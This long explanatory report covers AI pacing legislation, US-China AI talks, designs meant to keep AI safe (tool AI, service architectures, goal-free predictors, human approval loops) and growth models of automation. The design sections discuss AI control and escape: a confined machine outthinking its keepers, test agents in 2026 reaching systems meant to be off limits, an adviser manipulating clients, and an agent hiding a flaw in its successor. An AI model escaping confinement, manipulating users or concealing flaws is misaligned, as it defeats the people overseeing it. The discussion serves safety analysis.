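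*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Regulators could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. The essay also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027.

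Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, but he gave no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed capability limits. They would restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would be raised as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests.

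More efficient training does not weaken a capability limit, because the limit applies to what a model can do rather than to the computation used to train it. But developers can measure capability only after at least partly training a model, so they might discover only afterwards that they had crossed the limit. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

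Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. According to UA.News, he argues that companies capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas politicians are debating AI in public and voters distrust the industry. His argument is convincing about the debate so far, but it is weaker once an agency starts setting the details of capability thresholds, because few voters will follow that process.

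Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Their main disagreement is about how long safety research will take. The American lead over China and limits on Chinese access to chips might provide an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that a delay that long would probably require China's cooperation.

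The November elections improved the chances of an AI law in the United States but did not make one likely. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since several Republicans also favour action. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them.

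### What have the United States and China agreed?

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that American officials call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

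The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, by letting the two governments quickly establish that it was not a deliberate attack. But they first have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the channel but did not indicate whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

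Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

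Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to develop in stages, starting with measures that build trust and make each side's activities more visible. An incident channel could be one of the first steps. But Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times for *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His judgement fits what the US and Chinese governments have done so far. They have agreed to talk about accidents and to keep people in charge of weapons, but neither has accepted a limit on the AI its companies may train.

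## Can AI be designed to be useful without a runaway?

Even if governments never agree on a limit, developers could build AI that does useful work without leading to a runaway. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, proposed something like this in the 1980s. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would arrive fairly soon and would threaten people's place in the world. But he thought engineers could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results, and use them safely.

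Vinge rejected both physical confinement and built-in rules. He argued that a confined machine could outthink its slower human keepers. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so commercial competition would favour the dangerous model.

Vinge's prisoner wants to escape and has plenty of time to plan, but a machine may have neither that wish nor that time. Suppose a machine thinks a million times faster than people, but its operators restart it after every one-second answer. It would have less than twelve days of its own time to plan and would remember nothing after each restart.

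Vinge's doubts about confinement are more convincing for AI that works by itself for long periods. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems that their developers had meant to keep off limits. These agents were not superhuman, so confinement can fail well below the level of intelligence Vinge had in mind.

### Amplifying people instead

Vinge preferred to look at intelligence amplification, which makes people more capable by connecting them better to computers and to one another. In 1993 he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and building decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving them answers. He also considered direct links to the brain, which even at 100 bits a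 second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than pure AI, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. In any case, amplification would not avoid the Singularity, because Vinge counted it as one of the routes there.

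Another difficulty is that a human-computer partnership gives people influence only while they contribute something the machine lacks. After that, a competitor can do just as well without them. Kasparov played in the first prominent chess event for human-computer teams in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

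Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, apply a similar idea to AI research. They want developers to build AI that works well with human researchers, from choosing ideas to running experiments, so that both improve together. They argue that this would be faster and safer than trying to build AI that improves itself. Their goal is still superintelligence, so they would keep the self-improvement loop and include people in it. If people became the slowest part of that loop, a company racing its competitors would have the same reason to drop them as a chess team has to drop its human player.

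### What later designers take away

Other researchers have tried to keep the benefits of AI while removing whatever makes an agent dangerous.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What the designer removes | Does it prevent recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A question | Information or a plan | Independent action | No, though people must carry out the plans |
| Comprehensive AI Services | A bounded task | The completed task | A single agent with open-ended goals | No |
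| Scientist AI | A question and a possible answer | The probability of that answer | Goals and most means of acting | No |
| Aguirre's proposal | A task suited to a limited system | An answer or action | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Only if it also covers specialised AI researchers |

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky argued for tool AI in 2012, using Google Maps as an example. The program works out a route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it. A much more intelligent tool could suggest a medical treatment or a business plan in the same way. It could also suggest a better design for an AI system, so tool AI does not prevent recursive self-improvement. People would still have to build and test each design, which would slow the process.

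A tool could also influence its user. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a way to remove the incentive to do so. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 to a client who followed it, but the client has only a 50% chance of accepting it. Plan B would be worth 8, with a 90% chance of acceptance. An adviser trained to get the best results overall will recommend B, because 0.9 × 8 is 7.2 while 0.5 × 10 is 5. It could do better still by learning to manipulate the client into accepting A. An adviser trained to get the best result *assuming the client accepts* will recommend A and gain nothing by manipulation. But Drexler warned that customers may still choose whichever adviser is most appealing, as people often do with news.

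Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argued in 2016 that AI agents would outcompete AI tools. A tool has to wait for a person, which is a serious handicap in work such as high-speed trading. More importantly, Gwern argued that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power, while a tool depends on someone else to make these choices well.

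The market has so far moved in the direction Gwern expected, with programmers switching from chatbots to agents. Agents may not become the norm in every field, since a doctor may want a second opinion without wanting software to treat the patient. But AI research involves many small decisions and quick tests, so it is one of the fields where waiting for people slows work the most.

### Services that build better services

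Drexler's later proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, would replace a single general agent with many systems that each perform a bounded task. A translation service, for example, might need superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but it needs no goal beyond translating the text. Together, the services could cover everything people want from a general agent, including the development of new services.

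Drexler thought this arrangement would be easier to control, partly because developers can separate learning from use. A person keeps learning on the job, but developers can train an AI system and then release a fixed version, which they can test and compare with competing versions. They can also monitor which services a system uses. If a system for organising food production began using services for making nerve poisons, that could trigger a warning.

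None of this prevents recursive self-improvement. Drexler reasoned that if AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over those in AI research. One service might look for better training methods while others designed chips or ran tests, and their results would improve the next generation of services. He considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he even presented comprehensive services as the result of "recursive technology improvement".

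In the growth model, it makes no difference whether one agent or a thousand services do the research, so if a single self-improving agent could pass the threshold for a runaway, a collection of services with the same abilities could too.

AI systems already provide some of these services. In a test called PostTrainBench, an AI system tries to improve the performance of a language model that anyone can download. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the best score rose from 9.9% for a model from September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% for a system called Locus in August. Locus used Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus's additional software. The task is a bounded service of the kind Drexler described, but it produces a better AI model.

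Drexler thought people could supervise this process without slowing it down. He distinguished participation, or doing some of the work inside the loop, from guidance and monitoring. People who guide research set its objectives and judge the results, while people who monitor it watch for dangerous developments. Neither group has to approve every step. He argued that fast basic research could be safe because a new algorithm does nothing in the outside world until someone builds it into an application.

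This plan aims to make a runaway safer, not to avoid one. It might keep people in charge of what AI is for, which would count as shaping the Singularity. But monitors can help only if they notice a problem in time and are willing to stop the research, and stopping it causes the delay that Drexler hoped to avoid. The algorithms could also be dangerous if someone stole them.

Drexler argued that nobody would have a strong reason to build a general, self-modifying agent if services could do the same work. But he admitted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services would make such agents easier to build, and he expected someone to build them unless others actively prevented it. He was particularly worried about AI that pursues an open-ended goal, such as making money. An owner who wants income without supervising anything has an obvious reason to prefer an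 agent like that.

Today's AI also does not keep services separate. The same language model can translate a text, write code and give legal advice. A company that wants it to do only one of these relies mostly on instructions and permissions, and changing those is much easier than giving a model an ability it lacks.

### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, leads a project to build AI that understands the world but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI and argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and restricts the system's actions to giving probabilities.

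One part of the system develops theories that could explain the available data. The other part uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot pursue a plan from one to the next.

A prediction can still affect the world. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would have a reason to make such predictions. Bengio and colleagues would train their forecaster on fixed data, so it gets no reward for changing events. They would also ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer, or if the answer had no effect.

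Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. A program could automate this. The predictor would still have no goals, but the program around it would, and the combination could be as dangerous as any other agent. They propose using a second Scientist AI to block harmful questions and answers, but they think laws and treaties are also necessary.

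The same kind of predictor could check ordinary agents, blocking any action whose estimated risk of harm was too high. Bengio and colleagues say the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Developers would then need one as advanced as their best agent, which could be expensive and would give them less reason to wait for it.

Scientist AI could also speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues list helping to build superintelligence as one of its three main uses, along with scientific research and checking AI agents. They want people to use it to find out whether a superintelligent agent can be safe and, if so, how to build one. An untrustworthy agent might hide a flaw in its successor, but they expect Scientist AI to have no reason to. Using Scientist AI this way may make self-improvement safer without stopping it.

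The design is still a research plan. The strongest safety arguments apply to a system that has found the single best solution to its training problem, but a real neural network only approximates that solution. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but say researchers still need to study whether goals could emerge unexpectedly.

### Leaving out one of three properties

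Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that developers not build AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. They could still build systems with one or two of these properties. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, and a program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at one task but takes no actions.

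This would rule out the general agents that AI companies are trying to build, but an AI that does AI research may not need all three properties. It could work on training methods independently and with great skill while knowing little about anything else. If a rule allowed that system because it was narrow, the system could still help build the general one that the rule forbids. To prevent a runaway, the rule would have to cover what a system can build as well as what it can do directly.

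Aguirre did not expect developers to follow his proposal voluntarily. He also called for legal limits on computation and for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

### Keeping people in the loop

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in September 2026 that people remain the bottleneck between tasks. Suppose AI can instantly do a research task that used to take 40 hours, but a person still needs two hours to check the result and choose the next task. The work can then go at most 21 times faster, however capable the AI becomes. Narayanan thought closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, was a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

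A rule against closing the loop has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can check in advance whether a person must approve each new version. It would also apply to every design in the table, because it covers how people use AI rather than how they build it. According to Noahpinion, whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI has become the biggest question in the debate about pacing.

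Drawing the boundary would still be hard. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum essay, considers restricting AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that includes a person, but notes that someone could connect two permitted systems to make a forbidden one. A language model can also change its behaviour by keeping notes, without any change to the model. People who stay in the loop can still improve AI until it becomes dangerous.

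The rule's effect depends on how long people take to give approval. On the runaway curve with s = 1.2, where the first doubling of capability takes six months, the twentieth takes about 13 days. If every doubling had to wait two weeks for human approval, there could be at most 26 a year. That would turn a runaway into steady exponential growth, but at the maximum pace that growth would still use up the estimated room for better software in less than two years. A 90-day wait would allow only about four doublings a year, or a sixteenfold improvement. Developers could weaken either limit by making larger improvements between approvals, so the rule would also have to limit the size of each step.

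The person approving each version also has to understand it and be willing to reject it. Otherwise approval only adds a delay, which competition would constantly push companies to shorten. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that leading companies increasingly treat improving AI's ability to program and do AI research as a top priority. Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. Companies are therefore working to remove the human bottleneck even though they know the danger.

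Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place less weight on the speed of self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm does not give an AI system permission to move a bank's money. This is a good reason to control how people use AI, but outside limits last only as long as people maintain them, and someone who can profit by giving an agent more access has a reason to loosen them.

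### Can design work without policy?

Vinge was wrong to assume that safer AI must lose in the market. Suppose a company can buy either an agent that earns it $100,000 a year or a restricted system that earns it $90,000. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million in damage, its expected damage is $50,000 a year. A company that had to pay for all of the damage would choose the restricted system, but one that expected to pay only a tenth, or $5,000 a year on average, would choose the agent.

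Design can therefore succeed without new laws when the buyer would suffer most of the harm, as with an agent that might delete the buyer's own files. When other people would suffer it, Vinge's objection is strong, though liability law can change the result. But liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

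Even if every AI product on the market were safe, that would not prevent a runaway, because tools, services and predictors can all help with AI research. A developer that used them to get ahead would gain the advantage that Vinge described. The designs differ in how safe that research might be and in how much of it people would do themselves. Preventing a runaway would require limiting the research itself, and a company that did so alone would fall behind.

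Design could still make such a limit easier to agree on. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will cooperate more readily if they can get many of the benefits of AI more safely. Restricted AI could then help an agreement the way substitute chemicals helped the ozone agreement, but only if it is valuable enough that people don't feel they are giving up much.

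## Could AI transform the economy without superintelligence?

Vinge thought that if people avoided superhuman minds, whether by treaty, by design or because nobody could build them, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took the idea from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end to progress. Stent expected people who grew up in comfort to lose the drive to achieve more, so that art and science would wind down while living standards stayed high. Vinge pointed out that Stent himself had said the development of intelligence beyond the human level would be enough to upset his forecast.

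Vinge did not explain in 1993 why nobody would absorb the riches, but his 2007 talk suggests a reason. He cited "Edelson's Law", according to which the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially. Vinge blamed this on technology advancing too fast for human minds to keep up, and thought people might begin to catch up if progress slowed. On this account, the supply of capable minds limits absorption. Human-level AI could remove that limit without being superhuman, because copies of it could analyse the neglected data and redesign the factories. Vinge's answer is therefore most convincing if AI stays well below the human level.

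In a 2004 talk, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling quoted Vinge's line about a glut of technology and said that it "sounds like a great description of the current historical epoch", according to the Long Now Foundation's summary. Vinge would have expected a glut in a world without superhuman minds, but Sterling's remark suggests that a glut can exist alongside great change. People in 2004 had more technology than they knew how to use, and it had changed their lives anyway. Sterling also remarked that computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks had not. Economists who disagree about AI disagree largely about how much the slow parts of the economy, like water networks, hold back the fast ones.

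### Judging AI by its effects

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of transformative AI. The first is the familiar comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is more detailed, and AI can meet it in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition.
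- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost to employing people.
- It can cause the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

An AI system could pass the first test by reading scientific papers, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it were useless at most other jobs. The wages test describes something closer to human-level AI. Karnofsky thought a system with such broad abilities would probably also far surpass people in some fields, though this alone would not make it a superintelligence.

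Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked, later stressed that by "transformative" it meant an extremely large change, bigger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". Other writers use the word for much smaller changes. To reduce the confusion, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed three levels of transformative change in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. All three require a practically irreversible change, one that even a motivated group with the necessary knowledge and resources could not undo. The levels differ in how much of society changes and by how much.

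| Level | What changes | Historical example | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
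| Radically transformative | Basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically useful tasks |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level here, so two people can agree that AI will be transformative while expecting very different futures.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their time could reach the first level if people used it widely enough. They also found it plausible that AI could reach the radical level without fully human-level intelligence, since many separate services might together replace most current jobs. They did not estimate how likely this was. They acknowledged that no single technology has clearly caused change on that scale. The industrial revolution seems to have needed a cluster of technologies, though they argued that AI might be such a cluster.

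A society can go through the middle level without its economy growing much faster. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. To change that rate, AI would have to do something those technologies did not.

### Workers that investment can build

An economy growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 30%, it doubles in 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive only when yearly world output is more than 30% above its highest previous level, so merely recovering from a crash doesn't count.

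Rich economies cannot grow this fast today partly because investment adds machines but not workers. In a standard model, output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 23%, because each worker can make use of only so much equipment. If AI can replace people at any job, investment can increase L as well. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and the extra output pays for more AI workers and more machines. Growth could then stay fast even if technology stopped improving.

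How fast depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of adding an AI worker as productive as the average American worker, and s is the share of output that people save and invest. If they save 20%, an AI worker can cost at most about $15,000. If they save 40%, the limit is about $40,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost $15,000, based on 2023 computing prices and a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. This only just meets the condition. If the brain performs ten times as many operations and AI needs to match it, an AI worker costs $150,000, and an economy would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out robots. An industrial welding robot cost about $100,000, so physical work alone could put the average cost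 above the limit. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times cheaper after a decade, and AI might use computation more efficiently than the brain does.

Hanson disputed Vinge's account of the Singularity in 1998 and published a simple model of machine intelligence in 2001. Erdil and Besiroglu report that economic growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers were improving. Someone can therefore reject the idea of an unknowable future and still expect rapid change.

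Research could make growth accelerate further. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling research effort eventually makes the American economy about 25% more productive. In the self-improvement model, this means the returns to research, r, are 0.32, which is far too low for research alone to cause runaway growth. But if AI can do all the work in the economy, doubling every input doubles output directly, and the extra research makes those inputs 25% more productive, so output eventually rises to 2.5 times its original level. Because each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, growth keeps speeding up.

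A good objection to treating AI workers like extra people is that extra people also buy goods. When the number of AI workers doubles, the same people have to consume twice as much each, and they may want better products instead of more of the old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu thought there was some truth in this, especially if AI could not speed up research, but replied that most people live far below the standard of the richest in their own country, so consumption could rise a great deal without any new inventions.

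Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that output could rise at least a hundredfold first. Only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land is built up, and people use a tiny fraction of the energy that arrives from the sun. At 30% a year, output would rise a hundredfold in less than 18 years. Limits on land and energy might therefore allow a period of explosive growth but end it quite soon.

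Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their argument requires AI that can flexibly replace human labour across the economy, but it doesn't require that AI to be more intelligent than the people it replaces.

### When some work stays slow

The result changes if AI can do only part of the work. Suppose it does a share p of the work k times faster, everything else takes as long as before, and every task is necessary. With the same total hours of work, output rises by a factor of

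1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour job 100 times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The job now takes 20.8 hours, so output rises by a factor of only 4.8. The table shows how the gain depends on p and k.

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times the output | 2 times | 2 times |
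| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

AI that does 99% of the work at ten times human speed raises output more than AI that does 80% of it instantly. A superintelligence that could do only office work might therefore add less to output than a much less intelligent system that could also cook, build and repair things. Any such advantage would be smaller if the superintelligence could design cheap robots, because they would increase the share of work that machines can do.

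The last few tasks to be automated also matter far more than the first few. If automated work takes no time, automating the first 50% of the work doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce modest growth for decades and very rapid growth at the end.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included bottlenecks like these in a 2019 growth model. It builds on a pattern named after the economist William Baumol, in which industries that become much more productive also become cheaper, so slow-improving industries take up a growing share of spending. Farming, for example, became so efficient that it now makes up only about 1% of the American economy, so further improvements there add little to total growth. In the model, growth can stay limited even when AI automates nearly everything, but it can become explosive if AI fully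 automates the production of both goods and ideas.

The formula above assumes that people cannot use more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can. At σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 or more, no task is essential. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 in its main calculations. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.5 in their example and cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour.

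The gain from automation also depends on what displaced workers do next. Suppose AI produces unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5. Output rises tenfold if nobody moves to the remaining tasks, and a hundredfold if everybody moves and is just as productive there. With σ at 0.3, the gains are about 2.7 times and 27 times. A large part of the gain therefore comes from people doing more of the work that machines cannot do, which depends on how quickly workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

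The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti give two examples in which workers do not change jobs. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. AI that could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. They intended these examples as warm-up exercises. The second is a poor forecast of such AI's effects because it leaves out the physical work that former office workers might take up and any discoveries the AI might make.

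### Slow growth, then fast?

For a while, the best-known forecast was much lower than any of these models would suggest for human-level AI. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the following decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the cost savings on that work. If AI affected 5% of work and made it 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's figures and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year instead.

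Over ten years, the two estimates amount to about 1% and 7%. Both cover only a limited set of tasks that AI might take over in that time, not a scenario in which AI could do nearly all tasks. Acemoglu also made his estimate before companies began using AI agents to do much of their programming. Newer models allow the range of automated tasks to keep growing.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment pays for computing power, computing power and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, and the resulting output funds further investment. The model also includes the costs of adjusting to rapid change. Users can vary the assumptions and test policies, which helps them find out why two forecasts differ. The results are only as reliable as the numbers they enter.

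Jones and Tonetti tried to base their assumptions on history. By their estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet economic growth did not rise sharply. They found that automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Without further automation after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

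For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business generally. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with other growth models that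 predict infinite income, something outside the model would stop growth first.

If a small share of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. They suggest that people may keep running kindergarten classes, rewiring renovated buildings and helping patients with dementia through confused nights for at least several more decades. In the slower of their two scenarios, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Decades of ordinary growth could therefore still be followed by an explosion in growth.

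Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links, economists' term for bottleneck tasks. Bayesian Investor sides with the optimists in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones. He or she expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the version of the fastest scenario that the post discusses, mainly because automation could happen earlier than Jones allows.

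The main weakness of relying on history is that firms used to automate one task at a time, with a different machine or program for each, whereas a general AI system that could learn any job might take over many tasks at once. Even computers, the closest precedent for rapid automation, were not general in this way. The problem for optimists is that the last tasks left are likely to be the hardest to automate. A forecast of 30% growth by 2040 has to assume that robots will be capable and numerous enough to do most physical work by then.

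Jones also argues, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. Large gains come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker may need to break only one. His example is AI that is superhuman at software engineering and helps someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such AI could be narrowly transformative, and harmful, long before it had much effect on growth.

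### Broad automation or automated research?

AI companies often suggest that AI will transform the economy by automating research, which will produce new medicines, new materials and better AI. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that most of the value will instead come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Their main reasons were that research and development has contributed less to past growth than many people assume, and that AI able to take over a researcher's whole job would need so many abilities that it could probably do many other jobs too.

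The estimate by Bloom and colleagues supports the first reason. If a tenfold increase in research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 10^0.32, output only about doubles. Broad automation could double output by doubling the number of machines and AI workers, and could then double it again. Much of the gain from new ideas also depends on building factories, running trials and training staff, which broad automation would speed up.

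The second reason is weaker. AI companies have automated much of their own programming, while AI still cannot do most physical work, so research done on computers may be easier to automate than Erdil and Barnett expected. This counts less against their view if they meant automating the whole job, because a researcher whose code is mostly written by AI may still choose the experiments and manage the people.

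AI research may also be an exception to the low returns in the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r in AI software, almost four times the figure for the whole economy. If that is right, automating AI research could bring broad automation much sooner, even if broad automation then produced most of the value. Erdil and Barnett's claim is therefore more convincing about where the value will come from than about what will determine when broad automation arrives.

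### How capable would the AI have to be?

None of these forecasts requires a single mind more intelligent than any human, but they differ widely in what they do require.

| Result | AI it requires |
|---|---|
| Irreversible change in one area, such as policing or war (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | AI that existed by about 2020, if widely used |
| Up to 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year (Aghion and Bunel) | AI that makes a limited set of tasks cheaper |
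| Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 (Jones and Tonetti) | Machines that improve as they have in the past |
| Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 (Jones and Tonetti) | Machines that improve at every kind of task as fast as in the computer industry |
| Growth above 30% a year (Erdil and Besiroglu) | AI and robots that can replace people in nearly all work, cheaply enough |

The last of these comes close to superintelligence, which need not be a single mind. A billion cooperating copies of a human-level AI might qualify, even if no copy were smarter than a good engineer. In these models, explosive growth is possible without any superhuman individual, but someone who counts the whole AI workforce as one system could reasonably say that the growth involved superintelligence.

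Reliability may be the hardest part of the requirement to meet. If AI systems often make mistakes or pursue the wrong goals, people will have to check their work, and every task that needs a person could become a bottleneck. Laws that require a human doctor or judge would have the same effect. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an unfavourable case in which a quarter of tasks still need people and σ is about one third. Even unlimited AI output on all the other tasks would raise total output only eightfold. Over twenty years, that is about 11% growth a year, well short of explosive. At 2% a year, the same increase would take about 105 years.

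## How far has AI in use changed things, and how fast does it spread?

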